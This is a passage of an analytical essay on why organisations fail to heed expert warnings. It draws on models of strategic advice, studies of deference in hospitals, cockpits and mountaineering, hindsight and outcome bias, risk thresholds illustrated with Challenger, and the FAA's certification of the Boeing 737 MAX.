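Even a small disagreement between the engineer and the executive makes warnings much less informative. At b = 0.05 they want nearly the same thing, yet the top label covers more than half the scale, so the engineer can tell the executive whether a problem is trivial or mild, but not whether it is bad or catastrophic. At b = 0.25 the executive learns nothing and chooses 0.5 whatever the engineer says.

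If a project manager reports instead of the engineer, and wants precautions 0.1 *lower* than the executive does, the intervals flip and the reassuring label covers everything from 0 to 0.7. A manager with a mild preference for shipping would therefore send the same "it's under control" message about most problems, including some dangerous ones.

The executive in this model is never fooled, because they know b exactly and discount by the right amount. Real executives have to guess b, and may dismiss an engineer as an alarmist. The model also leaves out evidence that the executive can inspect, such as a photograph of a burnt cell, and messages that the sender has something to lose by sending. McDonald's refusal to sign the launch recommendation was a message of this second kind, but Kilminster could sign in his place. The number of labels depends on the assumptions about the scale and the errors,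 so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

Advice can go wrong even when the adviser and the boss agree about almost everything. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, modelled an adviser who ranks the projects just as the boss does but doesn't share the boss's interest in choosing none of them. When choosing none is moderately attractive to the boss, the adviser leans towards projects that look good to the boss, even if both would be better off with another one. The battery engineer might want to redesign the cell, but expect the executive to reject anything so expensive and recommend a software limit on charging speed instead. The executive would then never learn that the redesign was the better fix.

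### Telling the boss what the boss already thinks

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, found that subordinates can have a reason to agree with their superiors even when the boss isn't vain. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the mechanism with the example of a boss who needs an estimate of some number. The boss has a rough guess, and an employee can produce a better estimate by working hard. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close it comes to the boss's own guess.

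An employee who has some idea of the boss's guess therefore has a reason to shift their report towards it. Say the engineer's tests suggest that the packs are unsafe to charge below −5 °C, and the engineer has gathered that the boss thinks the limit is about −15 °C. Reporting −10 °C will look to the boss like more careful work than reporting −5 °C. The boss also learns less than it seems, because the report partly repeats the boss's own opinion.

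A company could stop linking employees' pay to their boss's assessment. Employees could then be honest at less risk, but they would have less reason to work hard. Prendergast showed that this can still be the better choice. The pressure to conform is also likely to make decision-making more centralised.

Safety work seems especially exposed to this problem. A salesperson's results appear in the accounts, but if a launch has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, then 99 times out of 100 whoever predicted no trouble will seem to have been right. Tullock made a related point about government agencies and non-profits. As Econlib summarises it, supervisors who can't measure performance by profit fall back on things like flattery, seniority and popularity when deciding whom to promote. A company's safety team is in much the same position, even if the company makes a profit.

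The field evidence is suggestive but doesn't test Prendergast's model directly. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, cite earlier findings that managers and directors who seek favour tend to overstate their regard for the chief executive's judgement. They are flattering a person, while the employee in Prendergast's model distorts a technical estimate, possibly without wanting any special favour.

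The cheap-talk model and Prendergast's yes-men model can also predict opposite distortions. A cautious engineer in the cheap-talk model is tempted to overstate the danger, while an engineer with a confident boss in the yes-men model understates it. An executive who discounts every warning as exaggerated would therefore make a serious mistake if the engineers had already toned their warnings down.

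### Nurses who followed a dangerous order

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling tested deference on working hospital wards in 1966. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith phoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, said he was in a desperate hurry, and promised to sign the form when he arrived. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. The drug wasn't on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules didn't allow medication on a telephone order. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient received one.

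Of the 22 nurses, 21 went to give the drug. When Hofling described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, 31 said they would refuse. But the two groups differed in more than whether they received the phone call. Most of the second group were students, and they had nothing at stake when they answered.

The experiment is weak evidence about why the nurses complied, because Hofling didn't vary the conditions. About half of those who complied said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the dose was too high, which suggests inattention more than deference. The rest assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often phoned in orders and got annoyed when a nurse refused, so the rule against telephone orders was already weak.

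In a partial replication in 1977, Rank and Jacobson phoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose of Valium, and only 2 prepared to give it. These nurses knew the drug, recognised the doctor's name and could talk to colleagues. Rank and Jacobson changed all three conditions at once, so nobody can tell which made the difference. The 95% compliance in Hofling's study clearly doesn't apply to hospitals in general.

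More recent simulations fall in between. Delaloye and colleagues (2020) had an actor playing a senior physician give a wrong drug order to 48 teams treating a simulated child, and 24 teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when the actor behaved more hierarchically and when team members challenged each other poorly. Violato and colleagues (2022) had 59 students watch an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin, and 38 directly challenged the anaesthetist. Simply Psychology considers the Delaloye study the most trustworthy of the group on whether staff follow a senior's wrong order, because it used professional teams at several sites.

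Holding back a warning is also different from following an order. Nobody told Columbia's engineers to do anything dangerous, and to give a warning they would have had to raise the subject themselves.

### Aircrew who kept quiet, and aircrew who didn't

In *Silence That May Kill* (2012), Bienefeld and Grote asked 1,751 crew members at one European airline about times when they could have spoken up over safety. On average, the crew members said they had stayed silent in half of those cases, despite decades of industry training meant to prevent this. *Speaking Up?* (2017), an aviation blog's notes on the study, gives the figures by role.

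| Role | Respondents | How often they spoke up (0 = never, 100 = always) | Most common reason for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 261 | 87 | Fear of damaging relationships (53%) |
| Flight attendant | 849 | 58 | Fear of punishment (81%) |
| First officer | 334 | 31 | Fear of damaging relationships (43%) |
| Purser | 307 | 28 | Conflict between efficiency and safety (70%) |

Flight attendants had the lowest rank but spoke up about twice as often as the pursers above them, so silence doesn't simply increase towards the bottom of the hierarchy. Pursers had to keep the cabin running on time and deal with the captain, which made them middle managers of a sort. If the scores are treated as probabilities, a warning that had to go from a flight attendant through a purser would get through only about 16% of the time. This calculation is crude because flight attendants can sometimes speak to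 the pilots directly, but it suggests how a single layer of reluctant middle managers could block most warnings from below.

Another reason for silence, given by about half of the flight attendants and a third of the first officers, was that they expected speaking up to change nothing. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, which covered office workers and others outside aviation, the most common reason was fear of being seen negatively and so damaging relationships.

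The airline survey relied on what people remembered and were willing to admit, and it can't show that silence caused any accident. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) instead examined cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Research assistants marked each time someone raised a hazard, and found that at least one member of the flight crew had done so in all but two accidents.

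This finding and the survey's can both be true, although they seem to conflict. A crew member who has ten chances to speak and stays silent half the time will almost certainly speak at least once. The count also includes hazards that the captain raised, so it doesn't show that a junior pilot spoke up in every case. Crews often spoke too late to help, presumably because it is easier to mention a danger once it is obvious. The transcripts also contain no flights on which an early warning prevented an accident.

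Still, the recordings suggest that silence alone doesn't explain the accidents. On Kalitta 808, a flight engineer twice warned that the aircraft was losing speed, but the rest of the crew was busy looking for a strobe light marking the landing, and the aircraft stalled. On TWA 514, the first officer said, "I hate the altitude jumping around," and added that watching it gave you a headache. The captain was trying to see the ground and didn't respond, and the aircraft crashed after flying too low. The first officer had raised the right subject, but the remark was easy to mistake for grumbling.

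Noort and colleagues found that crews whose concerns met a poor response went on to raise fewer, though this explained only about 4% of the variation between accidents. They also report that colleagues listened less to junior crew than to captains. This result should be treated with caution because the printed test statistic would normally give a p-value of about 0.25, not the reported 0.002. The same kind of mismatch affects their finding that listening improved after the early 1980s, when airlines began to introduce crew resource management, which is training in teamwork and communication.

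Junior crew were also less likely to raise a hazard in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. The psychologist Geert Hofstede's power distance index scores this acceptance, and a 50-point rise on it made junior crew about 1.5 times less likely to speak up. But the researchers used the country where the airline was registered, since they didn't know the pilots' nationalities. Power distance also had little relation to how well crews listened, so juniors in more hierarchical countries seem to have spoken up less without being ignored more.

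### Hierarchy on Himalayan expeditions

Hierarchy also has benefits. *Hierarchical Cultural Values Predict Success and Fatality in High-Stakes Teams* (Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015) found that Himalayan expeditions from countries with more hierarchical values got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died. The study covered 5,104 expeditions with 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. The records ran from 1905 to 2012, according to an interview with the researchers by the German broadcaster DW.

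Anicich and colleagues also questioned expert climbers from 27 countries, who expected a hierarchical culture to improve coordination but make team members less willing to speak freely and share information. In the expedition records, hierarchical culture was linked to summits and deaths only for groups, not for solo climbers. If people from hierarchical countries were simply bolder mountaineers, the link should also have appeared when they climbed alone. The results held when the researchers controlled for risk preferences, environmental conditions and other features of the expeditions and countries.

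The finding is still a correlation, and it relies on the values of whole countries. Nobody recorded whether a particular climber saw a storm coming and kept quiet. A simpler explanation for some of the deaths is that well-coordinated teams may send more people towards the top. *Fatalities in high altitude mountaineering*, a review of risk estimates, finds that the summit attempt is generally the most dangerous part of an expedition for its members, so such teams would probably lose more people even if everyone spoke freely. Human and environmental factors also confound estimates of mountaineering risk, according to the review. No one appears to have repeated the study with other data, so the finding about deaths is plausible but not established.

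### What would be lost without hierarchy

The higher summit rates support the claim that hierarchy helps people act together, though inferring cause from them has the same weaknesses. Country-level data on Covid-19 also support the claim. *Socio-Cultural Values Are Risk Factors for COVID-19-Related Mortality* found fewer deaths in societies with more traditional attitudes to authority, possibly because people there followed public health rules more readily. This is weaker evidence than the Himalayan records because countries differ in many other ways, including how completely they counted deaths.

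Organisations also need someone with the authority to end arguments. Downs thought that every large bureau needs a hierarchy of authority, and that unrestrained conflict at one level shifts power to the level above. The cockpit recordings contain disputes that went on too long. As one small aircraft was landing, the captain insisted that the wheels were down, the co-pilot insisted that they were up, and they never settled it. On Aeroflot 9981, the co-pilot asked to abandon a dangerous landing, and the captain first asked why and then agreed too late. Either captain could have used their authority to settle the dispute faster, but this would have helped only if they had decided correctly.

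The case for hierarchy is strongest when delay is dangerous, as in a storm or seconds before a landing. Managers deciding whether to launch or ship something usually have more time. In both shuttle cases, managers had time to hear the engineers out before using their authority. Crew resource management tries to keep the advantages of command by leaving the captain in charge, but it also trains crews to speak up and captains to listen. However, Noort and colleagues found that speaking up and listening changed over the years mainly at airlines from countries with low power distance, where juniors were already more willing to raise a hazard.

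## When is overruling an expert a mistake?

Managers are sometimes right to overrule an expert. Accident reports are little help in judging how often, because people seldom set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well, as Baron and Hershey (1988) remark in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. This is a serious objection to drawing lessons from Challenger and Columbia, because engineers may have raised equally worried objections before dozens of safe launches. Investigators also examine a decision already knowing how it turned out.

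### How knowing the result changes the judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes an experiment in which students in Jerusalem read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account. Others also read one of four endings, which the text presented as true. All of them then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. Students who had read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False endings had a similar effect. This effect, called hindsight bias, appeared in all 24 such comparisons, which covered four different events. People rated an ending as more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

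The ending also changed which facts students considered important. One sentence in the account described British officers learning caution only after sharp defeats. In a second group of students, those who thought the British had won rated the sentence's importance at 5.78 out of 7, against 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Knowing the outcome probably has a similar effect on investigators reading old memos. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the intelligence before Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

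Asking people to ignore the ending barely helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, the average effect was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when students guessed how others who had not read the ending would have answered. An inquiry does something close to this second task when it asks what managers should have known.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. Blank and colleagues (2026), whom Rubin quotes, think researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. Hindsight bias can't account for the Challenger warnings, since Boisjoly wrote his memo about "loss of human life" six months before the launch, but it could make the memo look more decisive than it would have looked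 in 1985.

Outcome bias is a separate problem, in which people judge a decision partly by its result even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate a doctor's decision to perform heart surgery on a man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable), the students gave the decision 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. In another experiment, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, students gave the choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

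This finding has replicated better. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the surgery experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version, and found a larger effect than the original. The effect appeared even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count. Still, paying attention to outcomes isn't always a bias. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew.

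### The cost of waiting and the cost of disaster

To judge a decision fairly, one needs a rule that uses only what people could have known beforehand. The simplest rule compares the expected loss from going ahead with the cost of delay. If p is the chance of disaster, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of delay, going ahead makes sense only if

p × L < C

or, put another way, only if p is below C/L.

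Suppose that losing a spacecraft and its crew counts as a $5 billion loss and that a delay costs $10 million. The launch should then go ahead only if the risk of losing them is below 0.2%, or 1 in 500. At a risk of 1 in 100, the working engineers' estimate that Feynman reported, the expected loss is $50 million and the launch should wait. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $50,000 and the launch should go ahead. The two groups could agree on the value of the crew's lives and still reach opposite decisions. Better figures for the loss and the delay probably wouldn't settle the argument, because the risk estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. With a $5 billion loss, both groups would make the same choice only if a delay cost less than $50,000 or more than $50 million.

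Waiting often removes only part of the danger, not all of it as the rule assumes, so the value of a delay depends on how much it reduces p. A later statistical analysis of Challenger's O-rings put the risk at 13% or more at 31°F and 2% or more at 60°F. If the true risks were 13% and 2%, waiting for warm weather would have been worth about 11% of L, or $550 million at these invented prices. A delay that changes nothing about the launch and teaches nobody anything is worth nothing, which is a fair reason to overrule an expert who wants more time but can't explain what for.

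L also depends on whose losses are counted. If the company making the decision would bear only $500 million of the $5 billion loss, its own threshold rises to 2%, so it would launch even if it accepted the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

### False alarms

Experts are often wrong, and a manager who has seen several false alarms has some reason to discount the next one. Suppose 1% of launches would end in disaster, and experts warn before 90% of these unsafe launches and 10% of the safe ones. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 planned launches, assuming the same $5 billion loss.

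| | Experts warn | Experts don't warn | All launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Chance of disaster | 8.3% | 0.11% | 1% |
| Expected loss per launch | $417 million | $5.6 million | $50 million |

A manager who heeded all 108 warnings would delay a safe launch 92% of the time and would probably get a reputation for timidity. But the delays would cost about $1.1 billion in total and, if they removed the danger, would prevent nine disasters costing $45 billion.

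If the manager overruled every warning, nine inquiries would each find that an expert had warned of the disaster, and none would examine the other 99 warnings. Anyone who read only the inquiry reports would think the experts were always right, when they were right one time in twelve. So the objection about inquiries is correct about the reliability of warnings, but unreliable warnings can still be well worth heeding.

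The experts' silence is also useful. Without their advice, every launch would carry a 1% risk, above the 0.2% threshold. When experts who would normally speak up raise no objection, the risk falls to 0.11% and the launch can go ahead. If fear kept them from voicing half of their warnings, the risk when they raised no objection would be about 0.6%, roughly three times the threshold, and the manager would have no way of knowing this.

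The manager should overrule the same experts if unsafe launches are rare enough. If only 1 launch in 100,000 were unsafe, a warning would raise the chance of disaster to about 1 in 11,000. The expected loss would be $450,000, far less than the cost of a delay. Managers who sincerely believe that a system is very safe can therefore reason correctly from a bad starting estimate and dismiss a warning they should have heeded. Their main disagreement with the experts is then about the starting estimate, which may never come up if they argue only about the latest warning.

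Sometimes it is right to refuse even a request for another test. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor had agreed to start treatment only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would raise her chance of cancer only to about 17%, so no result could change the decision, and the test had its own costs and risks. Students still rated doctors who ordered it far above doctors who didn't. People may likewise think less of a manager who turns down a useless check than of one who orders it.

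False alarms may also teach people to ignore real ones. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter that looked for this effect in South Carolina, where people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996 but the storm hit North Carolina. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions about leaving. That is reassuring, but the study covers only one pair of storms, and managers may not react as households do.

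### What a run of successes proves

Managers who doubt a warning often point to a good record, as Mulloy did when he defended the shuttle's booster joint by citing about 70 flights of the Titan rocket. A good record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of failure is 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, and the chance of 70 in a row is about 49%. Even if the chance of failure is 1 in 10, there is an 8% chance of 24 successes in a row.

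A run of 24 successes does little to show whether the true failure rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The run would be almost certain at the lower rate, but that makes it only about 1.3 times as likely as at the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally plausible should, after 24 successes, favour the lower rate by just 56% to 44%. A run would have to reach 299 successes before it had less than a 5% chance of happening at a failure rate of 1 in 100. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 by the same standard would take about 300,000 successes in a row.

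These calculations also assume that every flight is equally risky. The shuttle's earlier launches were all in warmer weather than Challenger's last launch, so their record was even weaker evidence about launching in the cold. And counting each flight as just a success ignores what the engineers saw when they took the boosters apart.

### Near misses

The flights that returned with damaged O-rings were near misses, which could have ended in disaster and didn't, partly by luck. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one.

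In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This is a problem for the decision rule, because a team could become steadily more willing to go ahead without changing the p in its documents.

Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from taking less care after a near miss. Newswise reports a later study by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin in which both the public and professional risk experts bought less flood insurance after a near miss. They were also less willing to evacuate from a hurricane if they had escaped an earlier one by chance.

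Taking some comfort from a near miss can be reasonable. If nobody knows how much damage an O-ring can survive, a damaged ring that holds is evidence that O-rings can survive that much. But the damage is also evidence that the joint it seals isn't working as designed, and people seem to give this less weight than they should. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes the riskier choices people make after near misses to base-rate neglect, paying too much attention to the particular case and too little to how often such cases go wrong.

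*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a hurricane experiment in which people took fewer precautions after learning of an earlier near miss that did no harm, but not when the account included obvious harm. An engineer might therefore do better to report how close a seal came to failing than to report that it held.

Most of this evidence comes from invented scenarios, and real near misses don't always make people complacent. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites some research in which farmers became more cautious after a near miss and some in which they became less cautious. Managers can also influence what an organisation learns from near misses. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA recorded them better and used them more when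 its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project.

### What makes an override defensible

The outcome of an override doesn't show whether the decision was sound, because a reckless override will usually end well and a careful one can end in disaster. An outsider who wants to judge the decision itself should first ask whether the organisation had stated a threshold before the warning arrived, as the woman and her doctor had in the X-ray case. Managers who set the acceptable risk after hearing the objection can pick a figure that the launch already meets.

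Managers who overrule an expert should also record, at the time, their own estimate of the risk, the evidence for it, and why they think the expert's estimate is wrong. If the only evidence for a risk of 1 in 100,000 were 24 successful flights, writing that down might lead someone to notice that 24 flights are too few to support the estimate. Fischhoff's students could not reconstruct what they would have thought without knowing the outcome, and a written record at least spares investigators from having to try. It may not prevent hindsight bias, though, since Blank and colleagues found no sign that researchers who register their predictions in advance are less prone to it.

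Organisations also need to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof, because that can settle the matter by itself when the evidence is thin. The costs of each mistake suggest who it should be. If a needless delay costs $10 million and a wrong launch costs $5 billion, the people who want to launch should have to show that the risk is below the threshold. For a change that is cheap and easy to reverse, it may be sensible to put the burden on those who object.

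The Challenger decision was a mistake by these standards, and would have been even if the joint had held. Nobody had agreed how large a chance of losing the crew was acceptable, and the burden of proof shifted to the engineers during the argument.

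## Why do regulators fail to act on what their own experts know?

A regulator can catch mistakes that a company's managers miss or choose to ignore, because it has its own engineers and doesn't have to meet the company's delivery dates. But it also has managers, deadlines and separate offices, so its experts' warnings can get lost or overruled just as they can at NASA. It also gets most of its information about the product from the company seeking approval.

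Both problems affected the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in March 2017. Two crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its language is often accusatory. But it quotes many internal e-mails and relies on separate reviews by the Transportation Department's inspector general and an international panel of aviation authorities.

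### What the MCAS software did

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 because it thought it had no time to design a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. As a result, when the wing met the oncoming air steeply (a high angle of attack), thrust could push the nose up further and risk a stall. At these angles, the control column also didn't resist the pilot's pull as smoothly as FAA rules required.

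Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

Dominic Gates and Mike Baker reported in The Seattle Times in 2019 that MCAS originally worked only in fast, tight turns. It activated only when the angle of attack and g-force were both high, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds to fix a handling problem near the stall. The new version no longer needed the g-force signal and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it.

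The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after this change. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved it, told the committee's staff he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea. In March 2019, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

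### How delegated certification works

The FAA has used company employees to check compliance for more than fifty years. The system it applied to the MAX dates from 2005 and works roughly like this:

1. The FAA authorises a company to certify parts of its own work. The company then picks employees to act as "authorised representatives" of the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500.
2. For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which certification tasks to keep and which to hand over. It is supposed to keep anything novel or critical to safety.
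3. On a delegated task, a representative examines the tests and documents and decides whether the design meets the rule.
4. The FAA reviews some of this work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues the certificate. It remains responsible for the result.

Boeing paid and supervised the representatives. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a named contact at the agency. Under the newer one, Boeing managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to spare the specialists too many questions. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the earlier representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

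In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had faced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, knew of the survey but told the committee's staff that they didn't consider undue pressure a significant problem.

The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 representatives. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA had planned to retain approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

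### What the FAA was and wasn't told

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, and some documents called it new. But whether the FAA kept a certification task rather than delegating it depended partly on how novel the system seemed, and Boeing had a strong reason to make MCAS look familiar. In June 2013 a group of Boeing employees noted that presenting it as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorised representative approved the plan. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 MAX aircraft on firm order, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching to the MAX.

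*Unsafe at any AUC* adds that Boeing pointed regulators to the system's successful record on a military tanker, but the international panel considered the MAX version different enough to count as novel. The good record came from a different design, as it had with the Titan rocket before Challenger.

On the morning of 30 March 2016, Teal and Leverkuhn approved the more powerful MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA's training specialists for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The specialists, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

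FAA test pilots in another office did know about the change, because it affected their flight tests. They didn't tell the training specialists or the office overseeing Boeing, which is an example of structural secrecy within the regulator.

Other warnings never left Boeing. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew of the test. In December 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation. Colleagues explained the concerns away. The representatives did not tell the FAA about the test or the concerns, and no rule specifically required them to.

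The international panel thought that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on it and discovered that it could overpower the pilot's other controls. The panel reached this view after two crashes, but it seems reasonable. The FAA wrote 88 such papers on the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The FAA had already sent airlines an emergency instruction on how pilots should respond, though the instruction didn't mention MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It might have thought a few months' wait was tolerable because the estimated crashes were spread over several decades. But the estimate assumed that nearly all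 crews would react correctly, which the first crash had put in doubt. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### When FAA managers overruled their engineers

With MCAS, the problem was mainly that information did not reach the FAA's experts. The House committee also described three cases in which FAA engineers saw a hazard but their managers sided with Boeing or left the decision to the company.

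**Batteries on the 787.** Boeing's 787 Dreamliner used lithium batteries, which can catch fire. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that during certification a colleague had proposed enclosing them in a steel container. FAA managers didn't support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided the batteries needed no enclosure. After two battery incidents with fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the whole fleet. It then required a steel container vented to the outside.

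If an engine bursts, fragments can cut the controls, as happened to a DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City in 1989, killing 112 people. In 1997 the FAA accepted the rudder cables on an earlier 737 but warned Boeing that new engines would mean another review. When the 737 MAX came up for certification, at least six FAA specialists refused to agree that its cables met the rule. A panel of engineers and managers agreed with the specialists in January 2017, and so did the board that had set up the panel. The responsible manager replied that the certification had followed all rules and procedures and closed the matter, although by the committee's count 18 FAA officials had recommended the opposite.

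**Lightning protection on the 787.** Before the FAA had approved the change, Boeing built about 40 sets of wings without a copper foil that helps keep lightning from igniting the fuel. The FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. In June an FAA employee objected in a memo that the agency was delegating the related safety assessment because it could not otherwise "support the airplane delivery schedule". Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said that Boeing was free to build what it liked at its own financial risk, as long as it delivered nothing unapproved. Some FAA staff thought that Boeing had built the wings first to make refusal too expensive.

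Only the battery decision led to a known failure. The same company's aircraft crashed for a different reason, which doesn't show that the other two decisions were mistakes. A count of 18 officials doesn't settle an engineering question either. The rudder decision still looks hard to defend, because the manager answered a technical objection with a statement about procedure. The committee found no persuasive record of a reason to think the engineers were wrong about the cables.

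The FAA's own staff survey, completed in February 2020, suggests that these disputes affected morale. In the aircraft certification service, 56% of respondents thought that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Across the wider safety organisation, 49% believed that the agency would not address concerns they raised. But 69% said they were comfortable reporting safety issues, so many FAA experts apparently felt able to speak up but doubted that it would make a difference. Only a quarter of employees responded, however, and unhappy ones may have been more likely to respond.

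### The prosecution, the new law and the door plug

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed the same day to defer prosecution, and Boeing admitted responsibility. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only person to stand trial.

Congress had changed the certification law a few weeks before the charge, with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It gives the FAA a say over who becomes a representative, lets representatives contact the agency directly, and penalises managers who interfere with them. These measures closely match the failures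 over MCAS. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees still saw the company's safety culture very differently.

By then another MAX had failed. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that four bolts were missing from the plug. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it to repair some rivets and left no record of doing so, so nobody checked that the bolts had gone back in. In 2025 the board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. It also criticised the FAA, whose audits had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with its records of removed parts.

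The new law dealt mainly with design approval, so the door plug case is not a fair test of it. But the case suggests that delegation was not the only problem, because the FAA itself was inspecting the factory and had seen similar lapses before.

The blowout came two days before Boeing's agreement with prosecutors was due to expire. In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud. A plea deal followed, but Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve it. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute. Fortune reported that Boeing would in return pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and that it could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor.

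O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he believed he had no power to refuse, though FlightGlobal quoted him as saying that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". Some of the victims' families appealed, but the case ended without a conviction when the Fifth Circuit rejected their petitions in March 2026. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, the court held that the law on victims' rights did not let it review whether the dismissal served the public.

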